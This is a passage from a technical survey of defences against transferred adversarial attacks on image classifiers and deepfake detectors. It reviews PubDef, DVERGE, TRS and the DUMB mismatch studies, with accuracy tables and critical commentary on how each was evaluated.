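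Rando and colleagues began with standard multi-step adversarial training of the head, using perturbations computed on the model being trained. This worked for small budgets but collapsed for larger ones. At a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), the attack moved images to regions of the frozen network's output space where the head could no longer tell the classes apart. They attribute the collapse to the frozen features.

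Next they computed PGD perturbations on a static surrogate and trained on either clean images or their perturbed versions, chosen at random for each batch. With a training budget of 0.03, clean accuracy was 93.3%, compared with 97.3% for the undefended model. Average accuracy over eight attacks rose from 24.0% to 87.3%. Under the worst of the eight, an attack transferred from a larger DINO model, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 66.0%.

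Seven of these eight attacks were generated on the undefended version with the same frozen network, and the eighth on the larger model. None targeted the defended model, so the results measure transfer accuracy, mostly with an attacker's surrogate very similar to the defender's. Accuracy was higher on PGD images with the training budget (98.7%) than on clean images, which suggests that the head had partly learned to recognise this kind of perturbation.

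Rando and colleagues leave attacks designed against the defended model to future work, but their failed attempt at standard adversarial training suggests that the model's white-box accuracy at the same budget is probably low. If no head can separate the classes once an attacker exploits the frozen features directly, a head trained on a surrogate's perturbations can't either.

A side experiment reproduced the finding of Fowl and colleagues. A linear head trained only on PGD images with a budget of 0.03 classified 99.86% of such images correctly, but only 0.61% of clean ones. This failure occurred even though the features were frozen, but mixing in clean batches prevented it.

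### A two-stage stand-in for adversarial training

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, use fixed perturbations for a different purpose. Adversarial training is hard to analyse mathematically because the perturbations and the weights keep changing in response to each other. They replace it with a simpler procedure:

```
classifier_1 = train(x, y)
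d = single_step(classifier_1, x, y)
classifier_2 = train(x + d, y)
```

One question is how adversarial training affects distribution robustness, which is accuracy on test data that differ systematically from the training data. In a standard example, most waterbirds in the training photographs appear in front of water. A classifier that relies on the background does well on similar photographs but fails on a waterbird in a forest.

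Their model of this problem has a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it only in a fraction ζ of the training examples. Both features are noisy, and the separability of each is the distance between the two classes relative to the noise. The test data are balanced, so the spurious feature does not help predict the label there.

With a linear classifier and a per-feature budget, the attack shifts each example by $-\varepsilon\, y\, \operatorname{sign}(w)$, as in the three-feature example. This shift is the same for all examples with the same label, so it moves each class's average without changing the shape of its distribution. We can therefore derive the best classifier for the perturbed data.

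Earlier work had found that adversarial training often makes models rely more on spurious features, but Wang and colleagues find exceptions. Perturbations with a budget of 0.01 per feature can improve accuracy on the balanced test data when the spurious correlation is moderate, or when it is strong but the core feature is easier to separate. They can reduce accuracy when the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate.

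To check whether perturbations fixed in advance could stand in for ones recomputed during training, Wang and colleagues also ran adversarial training with new perturbations at every step. Both procedures changed accuracy in the same pattern across different separabilities and values of ζ. The test used a linear classifier on artificial data with two features. It measured accuracy on shifted data but not under attack.

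Good agreement is unsurprising in this setting because the per-feature perturbation depends only on the signs of the two weights, so recomputing it changes nothing unless a weight changes sign. Perturbations for a deep network trained on photographs are far less constrained, and the two procedures can give opposite results. Fowl and colleagues followed the same two stages with a stronger attack, and clean accuracy fell to 6.25%, whereas adversarial training on the victim keeps it around 80% or higher. Wang and colleagues leave complex data to future work and describe a full theory of adversarial training with repeated perturbations as an open problem.

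## 2023–2024: Training against public models to resist transferred attacks

A model trained on a surrogate's fixed perturbations remains vulnerable to worst-case perturbations, but this matters less if attackers cannot get its weights. The defender could then train only against attacks that don't require the weights, hoping to lose less clean accuracy. PubDef (2023) does this with stored perturbations from a few public models. Most earlier defences against transferred attacks combined several networks.

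### Ensembles whose members have different weaknesses

An ensemble classifies an image by averaging the outputs of several networks. If a perturbation fools only one or two of them, the average can still be correct, even if each network is easy to fool on its own. Ordinary training rarely produces networks that are fooled by different perturbations, because networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same non-robust features.

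*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains the members of an ensemble to rely on different features. It takes two training images, $x$ and $x_s$, and changes $x_s$ until one of member $j$'s hidden layers represents it much like $x$. Ilyas and colleagues built their robust dataset in a similar way, but here the change must stay within a perturbation budget. The altered image still looks like $x_s$ to a person, but member $j$ tends to give it the label of $x$. The other members then train on this image with the label of $x_s$, which teaches them to ignore the features that mislead member $j$. Every member supplies perturbations for the others and keeps changing during training, whereas the surrogates in ensemble adversarial training stay fixed. In an ensemble of three, 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another at a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255),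 compared with 60% to 70% for an older method, ADP.

Yang and colleagues then attacked ensembles of eight small networks on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. To measure transfer accuracy, they used ordinary ensembles to make 30 perturbed versions of each image and counted the image as correct only if the defended ensemble classified all 30 correctly.

| Training of the eight networks | Clean (%) | Transferred attacks (%) | White-box PGD (%) |
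|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DVERGE | 91.1 | 65.0 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 79.4 | 74.9 | 48.9 |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0 | 76.8 | 40.8 |

On its own, DVERGE kept most of the clean accuracy but was less robust than adversarial training, even to transferred attacks. It also saved little time, taking 10.5 hours to train three networks, compared with 11.5 hours for adversarial training and one hour for ordinary training.

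*TRS* (2021) explains why it is not enough for the members' gradients to point in different directions. A gradient describes the loss only close to one point. If the loss surfaces are bumpy, two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have boundaries between classes that lie close together. For attacks towards a chosen wrong class with a limit on Euclidean length, the probability of transfer between models F and G is at most

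$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. $S$ is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input, $B$ is the greatest length a gradient can have, and β limits how fast a gradient can change from point to point. The numerator adds up the two models' average clean losses, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen class on a clean image. Making identical gradients perpendicular lowers $S$ from 1 to 0, which shrinks the middle term only from $2\varepsilon B$ to about $1.71\varepsilon B$. Shorter gradients shrink it in direct proportion.

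*TRS* therefore penalizes, for each pair of ensemble members, the absolute cosine between their gradients and the greatest gradient length that a search finds near the training image. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.01, the ensemble kept 50.5% accuracy under white-box PGD, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE. With the cosine penalty alone, accuracy was 0.0%. The full method's accuracy fell to 15.1% at a budget of 0.02.

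Both methods train the members of an ensemble to differ, but an attacker will use models from outside the ensemble. This may be why both methods did poorly in later tests against attacks from a broad set of public models. Under the most damaging of those attacks, DVERGE was 33.4% accurate and TRS 30.1%. Adding adversarial training raised these to 59.6% and 66.7%, still below the 68.8% of a single adversarially trained network.

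### An attacker limited to public models

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) ran those tests in *PUBDEF* and designed their own defence against a more limited attacker. This attacker can download any public model for the victim's task and attack it with full access to its weights. The attacker cannot see the victim's weights or training data, and cannot train or fine-tune a network. The attacker can submit perturbed images to the victim, but cannot run an attack that needs many queries. The defender knows the same public models.

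Sitawarin and colleagues argue for this narrower aim first because standard adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 11 to 18 points in their comparison. They consider that loss unacceptable for most deployed systems, and pointless if the owner can block white-box attacks by keeping the weights secret. The owner can also hinder query-based attacks by limiting the number of queries, watching for suspicious sequences, and returning only the predicted class. A transferred attack gets past all of these measures because it may need only one submission. In their conference slides, they compare secrecy, query defences and PubDef to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others.

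The assumption about queries is most plausible in settings like authentication and malware detection, Sitawarin and colleagues' examples, where a system may catch the attacker after one failure. The assumption that attackers cannot train a network is harder to defend. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that suitable training data may not be public and that training may take more expertise and money than the attack is worth. Whether the assumption holds depends on the task, and it is clearly false for classifying ordinary photographs.

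### The defence as a game

An attack in this setting consists of a public model and an algorithm for computing perturbations on it. With $s$ public models and $a$ algorithms, the attacker has $s \cdot a$ options. Sitawarin and colleagues first consider a defender who trains a separate network against each option and picks one of these networks at random for each incoming image. The defender's payoff is accuracy, which the attacker tries to minimise.

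For example, suppose there are two attacks and two specialised networks, each with 95% accuracy under the attack it trained on and 45% under the other. If the defender always uses the same network, the attacker chooses the other attack and holds accuracy to 45%. If the defender tosses a coin, accuracy is 70% whichever attack comes. In general, let $R$ be the table of accuracies for every combination of network and attack, and let $\pi_D$ and $\pi_A$ be the two sides' probabilities of choosing each option. The best payoff that the defender can guarantee is

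$$\max_{\pi_D} \min_{\pi_A} \; \pi_D^\top R\, \pi_A$$

John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that optimal probabilities exist for both sides, and linear programming finds them efficiently. Sitawarin and colleagues filled in the table for CIFAR-10 using four public models, with PGD as the only algorithm, and four specialised networks. The guaranteed payoff was 73.0%.

A single network trained on all four attacks does much better. It minimises

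$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{i} \pi_i\, L(\theta, x_{\text{adv},i}, y)\Big]$$

where $x_{\text{adv},i}$ is the image perturbed by attack $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the weight given to that attack. With equal weights, this network's accuracy under the four attacks was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%. Even the lowest of these is 17 points above the payoff for choosing among specialists. The defender loses a mathematical guarantee, because accuracy no longer depends linearly on the attacker's probabilities and nobody knows an efficient way to find the equilibrium.

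The clean loss in the formula protects the network from the collapse that Fowl and colleagues found when they trained only on stored perturbations. None of the perturbations come from the model being trained, so PubDef tests whether surrogate perturbations are enough on their own, a question that ensemble adversarial training had left open.

Sitawarin and colleagues also tried weights that change during training. In one variant, the network trains only on whichever stored attack currently raises its loss most:

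$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \max_i L(\theta, x_{\text{adv},i}, y)\Big]$$

This resembles the min-max objective of standard adversarial training, but the maximum is over a few stored perturbations instead of all perturbations within the budget. On CIFAR-10, it gave 87.0% accuracy under the most damaging transferred attack, slightly less than the 88.6% from picking one of the attacks at random in each training step.

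### Choosing the surrogates

Training against every public model would take a lot of computation, so the defender needs a small set that represents the rest. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how a public model was trained matters more than its architecture. They sorted the models into four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel, adversarial training with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, and training to cope with image corruptions such as noise or blur.

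They take one surrogate model from each group. In each of the three robust groups, they start with the model that is best at that group's type of robustness, and in the ordinary group they start with an arbitrary model. After training, they attack the victim from every public model. If another model in a group does more damage than the chosen one, they replace the chosen one with it and train again. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet each needed one replacement, and CIFAR-10 needed none. They used only three surrogates for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because they could hardly find public models trained with a Euclidean limit on perturbation size.

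The swap was based on results for the same public models later used for testing, so those models were not strictly held out for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 results don't have this problem because the first choice was kept.

The training perturbations come from PGD alone. For each surrogate, Sitawarin and colleagues computed four perturbed versions of every training image from different random starting points, and picked one at random each time they needed it. The number of versions had little effect on accuracy under the most damaging attack. Storing one version instead of four lowered this accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet, while storing eight raised it by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10.

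### Accuracy under 264 transferred attacks

For each dataset, the test combined 24 public models, half with ordinary and half with robust training, with 11 attack algorithms, giving 264 attacks. The table lists accuracy under the most damaging attack. The adversarially trained networks are the best on RobustBench with the same architecture as the PubDef network, which is a wide ResNet for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

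| Dataset | Defence | Clean (%) | Most damaging transferred attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training on the victim | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 81.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training on the victim | 68.8 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet | None | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training on the victim | 63.0 | 36.2 |
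| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 |

PubDef beats adversarial training by wide margins on both measures in all three datasets. Its clean accuracy is within 2 points of an undefended network's on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but 5 points lower on CIFAR-100. The abstract of *PUBDEF* gives 62% for ImageNet instead of 63.0% because the two figures come from networks trained with different weightings of the attacks. The random choice that worked best on CIFAR-10 reached only 58.6% on ImageNet.

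The measure is slightly more favorable to the defender than the one Yang and colleagues used, because it assumes that the attacker picks one attack and applies it to every test image. An attacker who submits several perturbed versions of the same image needs only one to work, and the threat model does not forbid a handful of attempts.

Sitawarin and colleagues also tested attacks computed on several public models together. They built three ensembles, each with one model from every group, and ran all 11 attack algorithms on each. The PubDef network kept 91.7% accuracy under the most damaging of these 33 attacks, so combining models gave the attacker no advantage. The researchers left more sophisticated ensemble attacks to future work.

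*PubDef* compares training directly on perturbations from public models with a gradient-based defense, Frozen TRS. This variant of *TRS* applies the same penalties to a single victim and a set of fixed public models, pushing the victim's gradients away from those of the models an attacker would use so that perturbations transfer less. It reached 86.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.9% under the most damaging attack, both far below PubDef's results.

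### How far the protection extends

Training used perturbations from only three or four of the 264 attacks. Testing against all 264 instead of these few lowered the victim's worst accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. The most damaging attack on ImageNet combined several techniques for improving transfer and used a ResNet-50, the victim's own architecture, as its surrogate. Plain PGD did better than most of the more elaborate algorithms. Models with per-pixel adversarial training tended to be the strongest surrogates, most clearly on CIFAR-100. This fits the finding in *Defense That Attacks* that adversarially trained models produce more transferable perturbations.

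These small losses depend on having every type of public model in the training set. Sitawarin and colleagues trained more CIFAR-10 networks with one surrogate left out.

| Surrogates used in training | Clean (%) | Most damaging transferred attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| Without ordinary training | 95.4 | 83.4 |
| Without per-pixel adversarial training | 95.3 | 80.6 |
| Without Euclidean adversarial training | 95.0 | 60.1 |
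| Without corruption training | 94.9 | 56.9 |

In every case, the most damaging attack came from the missing group. Without a surrogate from either of the last two groups, the network resisted transferred attacks less well than the adversarially trained one, at 68.8%. The drop isn't simply due to having three surrogates instead of four, because the pattern remained when a second model from another group replaced the missing one. The gap for corruption training did become much smaller, though.

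PubDef thus generalises well to new models of the types it was trained against, but much less well to new types. This matters because a public model trained in a new way could appear after the defender has finished training. The theorem of Tramèr and colleagues also depends on new models resembling those used in training.

Training on one type can also protect against others. A network trained only on perturbations from the Euclidean group kept over 80% accuracy under attacks from the per-pixel group, and one trained only on the corruption group did equally well against attacks from ordinary models. However, training on the per-pixel group gave little protection against the Euclidean group.

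Adding surrogates from groups already covered hardly helped. Networks trained with 8, 12 or all 24 public models gained about one percentage point of accuracy under the most damaging attack and lost about one point of clean accuracy. Covering every group mattered more. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under the most damaging attack was 77.3% with one randomly chosen model from each group, but 62.9% when the random choice could miss whole groups.

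Sitawarin and colleagues propose that training against so few surrogates works so well because transferred perturbations occupy a small, low-dimensional part of the region that the budget allows. A network could then learn to resist perturbations in that part from a few examples, while white-box robustness requires it to resist them everywhere in the region.

They tested this by comparing the perturbations that different attacks produce for the same image. Unrelated directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image have a cosine close to 0, but the perturbations had an average cosine of 0.23 within the per-pixel group and 0.24 within the Euclidean group. For three randomly chosen images, about 15 dimensions were enough to capture 90% of the variation within each group.

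The evidence is suggestive at best. Each group contains only four models and 11 algorithms, so the 44 perturbations for each image can span at most 44 dimensions. Perturbations computed on the same model are also likely to resemble one another. Among the 12 ordinary models, the average cosine similarity was only 0.04, yet PubDef resists attacks from those models well when trained against only one of them. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that similarity doesn't explain this case.

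### White-box and query-based attacks

An attacker with full access to the weights can reduce the PubDef network's accuracy to 0% by running PGD for enough steps. As in the linear example, resisting perturbations from surrogate models did not improve worst-case accuracy.

The value of the defence therefore depends on how likely the weights are to leak. For illustration, suppose that an adversarially trained network keeps 50% accuracy under white-box attacks, about what Pan and Yao measured for a smaller one, and that attackers get the weights with probability $p$. On CIFAR-10, PubDef then has the higher expected accuracy under attack if

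$$88.6\,(1-p) > 68.8\,(1-p) + 50\,p$$

which holds when $p$ is below about 28%. The calculation leaves out clean accuracy, which favours PubDef, and query-based attacks, which count against it.

Sitawarin and colleagues used the Square attack to measure the effect of queries. This attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, based on the victim model's class scores.

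| Dataset | Defence | 100 queries (%) | 1,000 queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 36.6 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training on the victim | 77.9 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training on the victim | 55.9 | 41.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 13.5 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | None | 49.9 | 17.9 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training on the victim | 58.4 | 57.6 |
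| ImageNet | PubDef | 55.1 | 32.3 |

A thousand queries are enough to undo most of PubDef's protection on the two CIFAR datasets. Returning only the predicted class makes attacks harder, but PubDef is still a weaker defence than adversarial training. With 1,000 label-only queries on CIFAR-10, the HopSkipJump attack needed an average perturbation of 0.047 to fool the PubDef network, compared with 0.154 for the adversarially trained network and 0.028 for the undefended one.

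Adding random noise to every incoming image helps because the attacker can no longer tell whether a small change in the scores comes from the latest perturbation or from the noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.02, PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 Square queries rises from 8.8% to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% that adversarial training reaches with the same noise.

The noise greatly reduces PubDef's advantage on clean images. PubDef's clean accuracy falls from 96.1% to 88.9%, while that of the adversarially trained network barely changes, from 85.3% to 85.0%, so PubDef's lead shrinks from 11 points to 4. At half the noise, PubDef has 92.6% clean accuracy and 75.6% accuracy after 1,000 attack queries. An attacker who can make more queries could submit each image several times and average the answers, which cancels part of the noise.

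### Training time

Let $T$ be the time that one epoch of standard ten-step adversarial training takes, and $N$ the number of epochs. Standard training then takes $NT$. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate the time for PubDef as

$$16T + 0.2\,NT$$

The first term is the computation needed to generate the stored perturbations. With four surrogates, four versions and ten attack steps, each training image takes 160 steps, about as many as in 16 epochs of adversarial training. The second term is the computation needed for the updates. Each update uses a clean and a perturbed image but runs no attack, so it takes about a fifth as long as an adversarial training update.

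| Epochs | PubDef | Adversarial training on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20T | 20T |
| 50 | 26T | 50T |
| 200 | 56T | 200T |

PubDef saves time only in runs longer than 20 epochs. The defender can reuse the stored perturbations to train other networks or test settings, so a second run of 50 epochs takes only 10T. Storing one version of each image instead of four cuts the first run to 14T and the break-even point to 5 epochs.

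The formula excludes the work of training the four surrogates, two of which needed adversarial training themselves. It also excludes attacking the finished network from every public model and training again after a swap. It assumes that each update uses one randomly chosen attack, but the ImageNet network with 62.3% accuracy trained on perturbations from all three surrogates in every update. This required four images per update instead of two, so the second term is probably closer to $0.4\,NT$.

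PubDef saves no time over single-step training on the victim. Single-step training takes 2 forward-and-backward passes per image in each epoch, about the same as PubDef's updates alone. Over 50 epochs, single-step training takes 100 passes per image, PubDef takes 260 and ten-step training takes 550. The stronger reason to choose PubDef is therefore its accuracy on clean images and under transferred attacks.

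### Limits of the defence, and later tests

Sitawarin and colleagues name three limitations of PubDef, including that it suits only models whose weights stay secret. Attackers can extract the weights if a company ships the model inside a product, and Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier work on Google's filter for phishing pages and on Tesla's Autopilot. Yang and colleagues add that attackers can sometimes learn about a model's internals from its outputs alone, so protecting the weights file may not be enough.

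An attacker with enough money could also train a private surrogate. The attacker would have to collect images and either pay people to label them or use the victim model's predictions as labels. Results for DVERGE suggest that this could make attacks much more effective. The accuracy of its eight-network ensemble fell from 65.0% to 32.0% when the attackers' surrogates were ensembles trained with the same defence.

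None of the 24 public models in the PubDef tests was trained with PubDef. A surrogate trained that way might be particularly effective, since an attacker who knows the method can download the same public models and repeat the procedure. If owners of PubDef networks publish them, even attackers who cannot train a model will have such surrogates.

PubDef remains limited to perturbations with a per-pixel budget. Sitawarin and colleagues did not test larger changes to a few pixels, rotations, or other alterations that an attacker might prefer.

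A brief search found no evaluation of PubDef by other researchers and no attack designed to defeat it. This gap matters because many defences have done well in their inventors' tests but failed once others adapted their attacks. *MAPE* (2026) addresses the same kind of attacker and also draws perturbations from several sources, but uses them to train a separate model that removes perturbations before classification. This model can protect new classifiers without retraining. The tests on classifiers outside the training setup compare MAPE only with two other defences that can be separated from the classifier, not with PubDef.

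## 2022–2026: Tests in which attacker and defender use different source models

In the PubDef tests, the attackers' public models and the victim were built for the same dataset. A real attacker may have collected different images, chosen another architecture or used an attack algorithm the defender did not expect. Recent studies vary these conditions separately. They also examine which surrogate an attacker should choose, and their findings seem to conflict.

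### Mismatches in images, architecture and class balance

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, sorted transferred attacks by what the attacker's surrogate has in common with the victim. The two models may share the source of their training images, their architecture, and the balance between classes in their training data. Each can match or differ, which gives eight cases. (DUMB takes its letters from "Dataset soUrces, Model architecture and Balance".)

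Those tests covered only victims with ordinary training. In *DUMB and DUMBer* (2025), Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues added adversarially trained victims. They used three two-class tasks: bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, and men or women. For each task, they collected one set of images from Google and one from Bing, chose three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11), and set one class to 50%, 40%, 30% or 20% of the training data. They trained each of these 24 combinations in ten ways, giving 240 models per task. They then ran almost 130,000 tests, using seven attacks computed on the 24 ordinarily trained models and six simple changes such as blur and noise.

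Each of the nine adversarial variants altered a fifth of the training images. The FGSM and PGD variants used stored perturbations from an ordinary model with the victim's architecture, and the Surrogate variant took them from the other two architectures. Only the Adaptive variant recomputed perturbations on the model being trained, with a budget that grew over time. The fixed budget was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 51/255, much larger than the 8/255 usual for CIFAR-10.

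Marchiori and colleagues measured the benefit of adversarial training by how much it lowers the attack success rate (ASR), relative to the same attack on an ordinary model:

$$\text{mitigation rate} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{ordinary}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{adversarial}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

A negative value means that adversarial training made the model more vulnerable, which happened in 20.53% of tests. Marchiori and colleagues emphasize two cases with several mismatches, which contain 32.0% and 28.7% of these failures. However, those two cases also contain half of all the tests, because half of the 24 surrogates differ from any given victim in both architecture and balance. The last column below therefore estimates how often adversarial training failed within each case.

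| Image source | Architecture | Class balance | Share of all failures (%) | Estimated failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | 1.6 | 8 |
| Same | Same | Different | 7.5 | 12 |
| Different | Same | Same | 2.2 | 11 |
| Different | Same | Different | 7.4 | 12 |
| Same | Different | Same | 10.8 | 27 |
| Same | Different | Different | 32.0 | 26 |
| Different | Different | Same | 9.8 | 24 |
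| Different | Different | Different | 28.7 | 24 |

Differences in architecture account for almost all of the variation in how often adversarial training failed. It failed in about a tenth of the tests when the attacker's surrogate had the same architecture as the victim, and in about a quarter when it didn't. Differences in images or class balance had little effect.

Most of these failures did little harm. In 72.5% of them, the attack had fooled the ordinary model less than 20% of the time. If an attack's success rate rises from 2% to 3%, for example, the mitigation rate is −50%, but the attack still rarely works. Against attacks that had succeeded more than 80% of the time, failures were rare, and the mitigation rate in them averaged −2.7%.

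The same correction applies to the training variants. Training on stored perturbations from other architectures failed in about 15% of tests, compared with 18% when the same two attacks were computed on the victim's own architecture. It also left performance on clean images almost unchanged, while the own-architecture mixture lowered it by 4.3%. The Adaptive variant gave the best protection against strong attacks, with a mitigation rate of up to 96.7% on bikes and motorbikes. But it failed in about 23% of tests, and its failures were the most severe, averaging −52.6%. Its growing budget may explain part of the difference, because the variants with stored FGSM and PGD perturbations used a fixed budget.

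### Five deepfake detectors

A deepfake is an image or video in which software has swapped, altered or invented a person's face. Detectors often rely on faint traces of the forgery, which small perturbations can easily disturb. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied the mismatch cases to deepfake detectors, keeping the class balance constant.

They chose five detectors that rely on different traces. Xception is a general image classifier. UCF uses traces that several forgery methods have in common, and RECCE learns to reconstruct faces as well as classify them. SPSL and SRM analyze an image's frequencies, where forgery leaves irregular patterns. The three attacks were FGSM, PGD with four steps, and FPBA, which was designed to fool such detectors by disturbing both pixels and frequencies. The perturbation budget was 9/255.

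The detectors and the models used to attack them were all trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of real videos and fakes made with four methods. Serrano and colleagues tested the detectors on held-out images from this collection and on Celeb-DF-V2, which contains fakes made with a different face-swapping method. The "cross-dataset" cases therefore test images from a dataset that neither the attacker's nor the defender's models were trained on. They do not test an attacker whose surrogate was trained on different data from the detectors.

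Adversarial training started from scratch for each detector, on a mix of 80% clean and 20% perturbed images. The perturbations came from one, two or all three attacks and were computed either on the detector's own architecture or on several surrogates. Even those computed on the detector's own architecture stayed fixed during training, because they came from a separate, ordinary version of the detector.

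The table gives the average success rate of the three attacks. Lower is better for the defender.

| Training attack | Source of training perturbations | FaceForensics++, attacker uses same architecture (%) | FaceForensics++, attacker uses another architecture (%) | Celeb-DF-V2, same architecture (%) | Celeb-DF-V2, another architecture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
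| PGD | Own architecture | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| PGD | Surrogates | 16.1 | 14.4 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| FGSM | Own architecture | 31.5 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| FGSM | Surrogates | 31.0 | 25.1 | 58.8 | 55.7 |
| FPBA | Own architecture | 28.6 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
| FPBA | Surrogates | 32.2 | 25.9 | 49.5 | 48.9 |
| All three | Own architecture | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three | Surrogates | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

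On familiar images, every strategy helped a lot. Surrogates helped most when the attacker used another architecture, lowering attack success by 12 to 20 points more than perturbations from the detector's own architecture. Clean AUC, the probability that a random fake gets a higher fakeness score than a random real image, fell only slightly, from 95.4% without adversarial training to 94.3% with all three attacks and several surrogates.

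These results are probably too favourable to surrogates. The attackers used the same five ordinary detectors that supplied the training perturbations, so no source model was held out. The tests also included no direct attacks on the defended detectors. Serrano and colleagues call the same-architecture case "white box", but the attacker has only the weights of the ordinary version. The 1.1% success rate therefore shows that a detector can learn to recognise attacks on its undefended version, but it does not measure white-box accuracy.

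### Unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar images

Serrano and colleagues also trained detectors on two of the attacks and tested them on the third. The training perturbations came from the detector's own architecture. Each cell below gives the third attack's success rate against ordinary detectors, then against the adversarially trained ones.

| Attack left out of training | FaceForensics++, same architecture (%) | FaceForensics++, another architecture (%) | Celeb-DF-V2, same architecture (%) | Celeb-DF-V2, another architecture (%) |
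|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPBA | 85.8 / 35.7 | 59.9 / 39.9 | 45.5 / 64.1 | 51.5 / 66.2 |
| FGSM | 71.7 / 29.7 | 56.5 / 38.9 | 48.4 / 55.5 | 49.2 / 56.5 |
| PGD | 99.6 / 29.7 | 89.8 / 39.5 | 65.1 / 68.1 | 66.7 / 72.9 |

On familiar images, adversarial training still protected against the attack left out of training, but much less well than training on that attack would have. On Celeb-DF-V2, all three attacks succeeded more often against adversarially trained detectors than against undefended ones. FPBA's success rate rose the most, from 45.5% to 64.1%.

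Training on more attacks did not always help against a new one. In the same-architecture case, PGD succeeded against an average of 50.6% of images when detectors had trained on FGSM alone and 52.3% when they had trained on FPBA alone, but 29.7% when they had trained on both. FPBA's success rate, however, rose from an average of 29.5% after training on PGD alone to 35.7% after training on PGD and FGSM. Serrano and colleagues conclude that attack diversity improves robustness to unseen attacks, but this comparison suggests that the choice of attacks matters as well as their number.

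The mitigation rates reported for Celeb-DF-V2 can be misleading. In the same-architecture case, PGD training raised average attack success from 53.0% to 58.4%, yet its mitigation rate was +10.3%. This can happen when a study averages mitigation rates instead of success rates. For example, if an attack's success falls from 10% to 2% on one detector and rises from 80% to 100% on another, the mitigation rates are +80% and −25%. Their average is +27.5%, although average success has risen from 45% to 51%.

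When the attacker used the same architecture, most strategies raised the attack's success rate on Celeb-DF-V2, and only training on FPBA brought it below the undefended 53.0%. Serrano and colleagues suspect that detectors overfit to the perturbations in their training data. Another reason may be that the detectors already worked less well on these images, with an AUC of 79.8% before adversarial training. The success rate counts every attacked image that the detector misclassifies, including those it would have misclassified without the attack. Since AUC doesn't give the number of such errors, the damage caused by the attack itself is unclear.

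### Can a model train on too many sources?

Serrano and colleagues warn that combining too many surrogates and attacks can harm training, based on results for two detectors in the same-architecture case. When training used three attacks on several surrogates instead of three attacks on the detector's own architecture, FPBA's success rate against SPSL rose from 7.3% to 21.4%, and FGSM's against SRM rose from 4.6% to 19.4%.

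Dilution could also explain this, because the perturbed images always make up 20% of the training set, divided equally among the sources. With three attacks on one architecture, each attack supplies almost 7% of all training images. With three attacks on four or five detectors, each combination supplies less than 2%. The test uses perturbations from the detector's own architecture, and the first strategy includes many more of these in training. To tell whether dilution or the mixture itself is harmful, an experiment would have to keep the number of images per source constant while adding sources.

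When the attacker used another architecture, attacks had an average success rate of 6.2% against the wider mixture, compared with 20.1% against the narrower one. For a defender who doesn't know the attacker's architecture, this improvement probably outweighs the losses on SPSL and SRM.

### When the attacker's surrogate is adversarially trained

In both mismatch studies, the attackers computed their perturbations on ordinary models. *Defense That Attacks* also tests perturbations computed on adversarially trained models. The study used Shafahi and co-workers' free method to train defended versions of 36 ImageNet classifiers, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The transfer tests used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each.

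The attack, called MIG, is designed to transfer well between different architectures. With perturbations of up to 16/255 on 2,000 images, the victims' average accuracy was:

| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary victims (%) | Adversarially trained victims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

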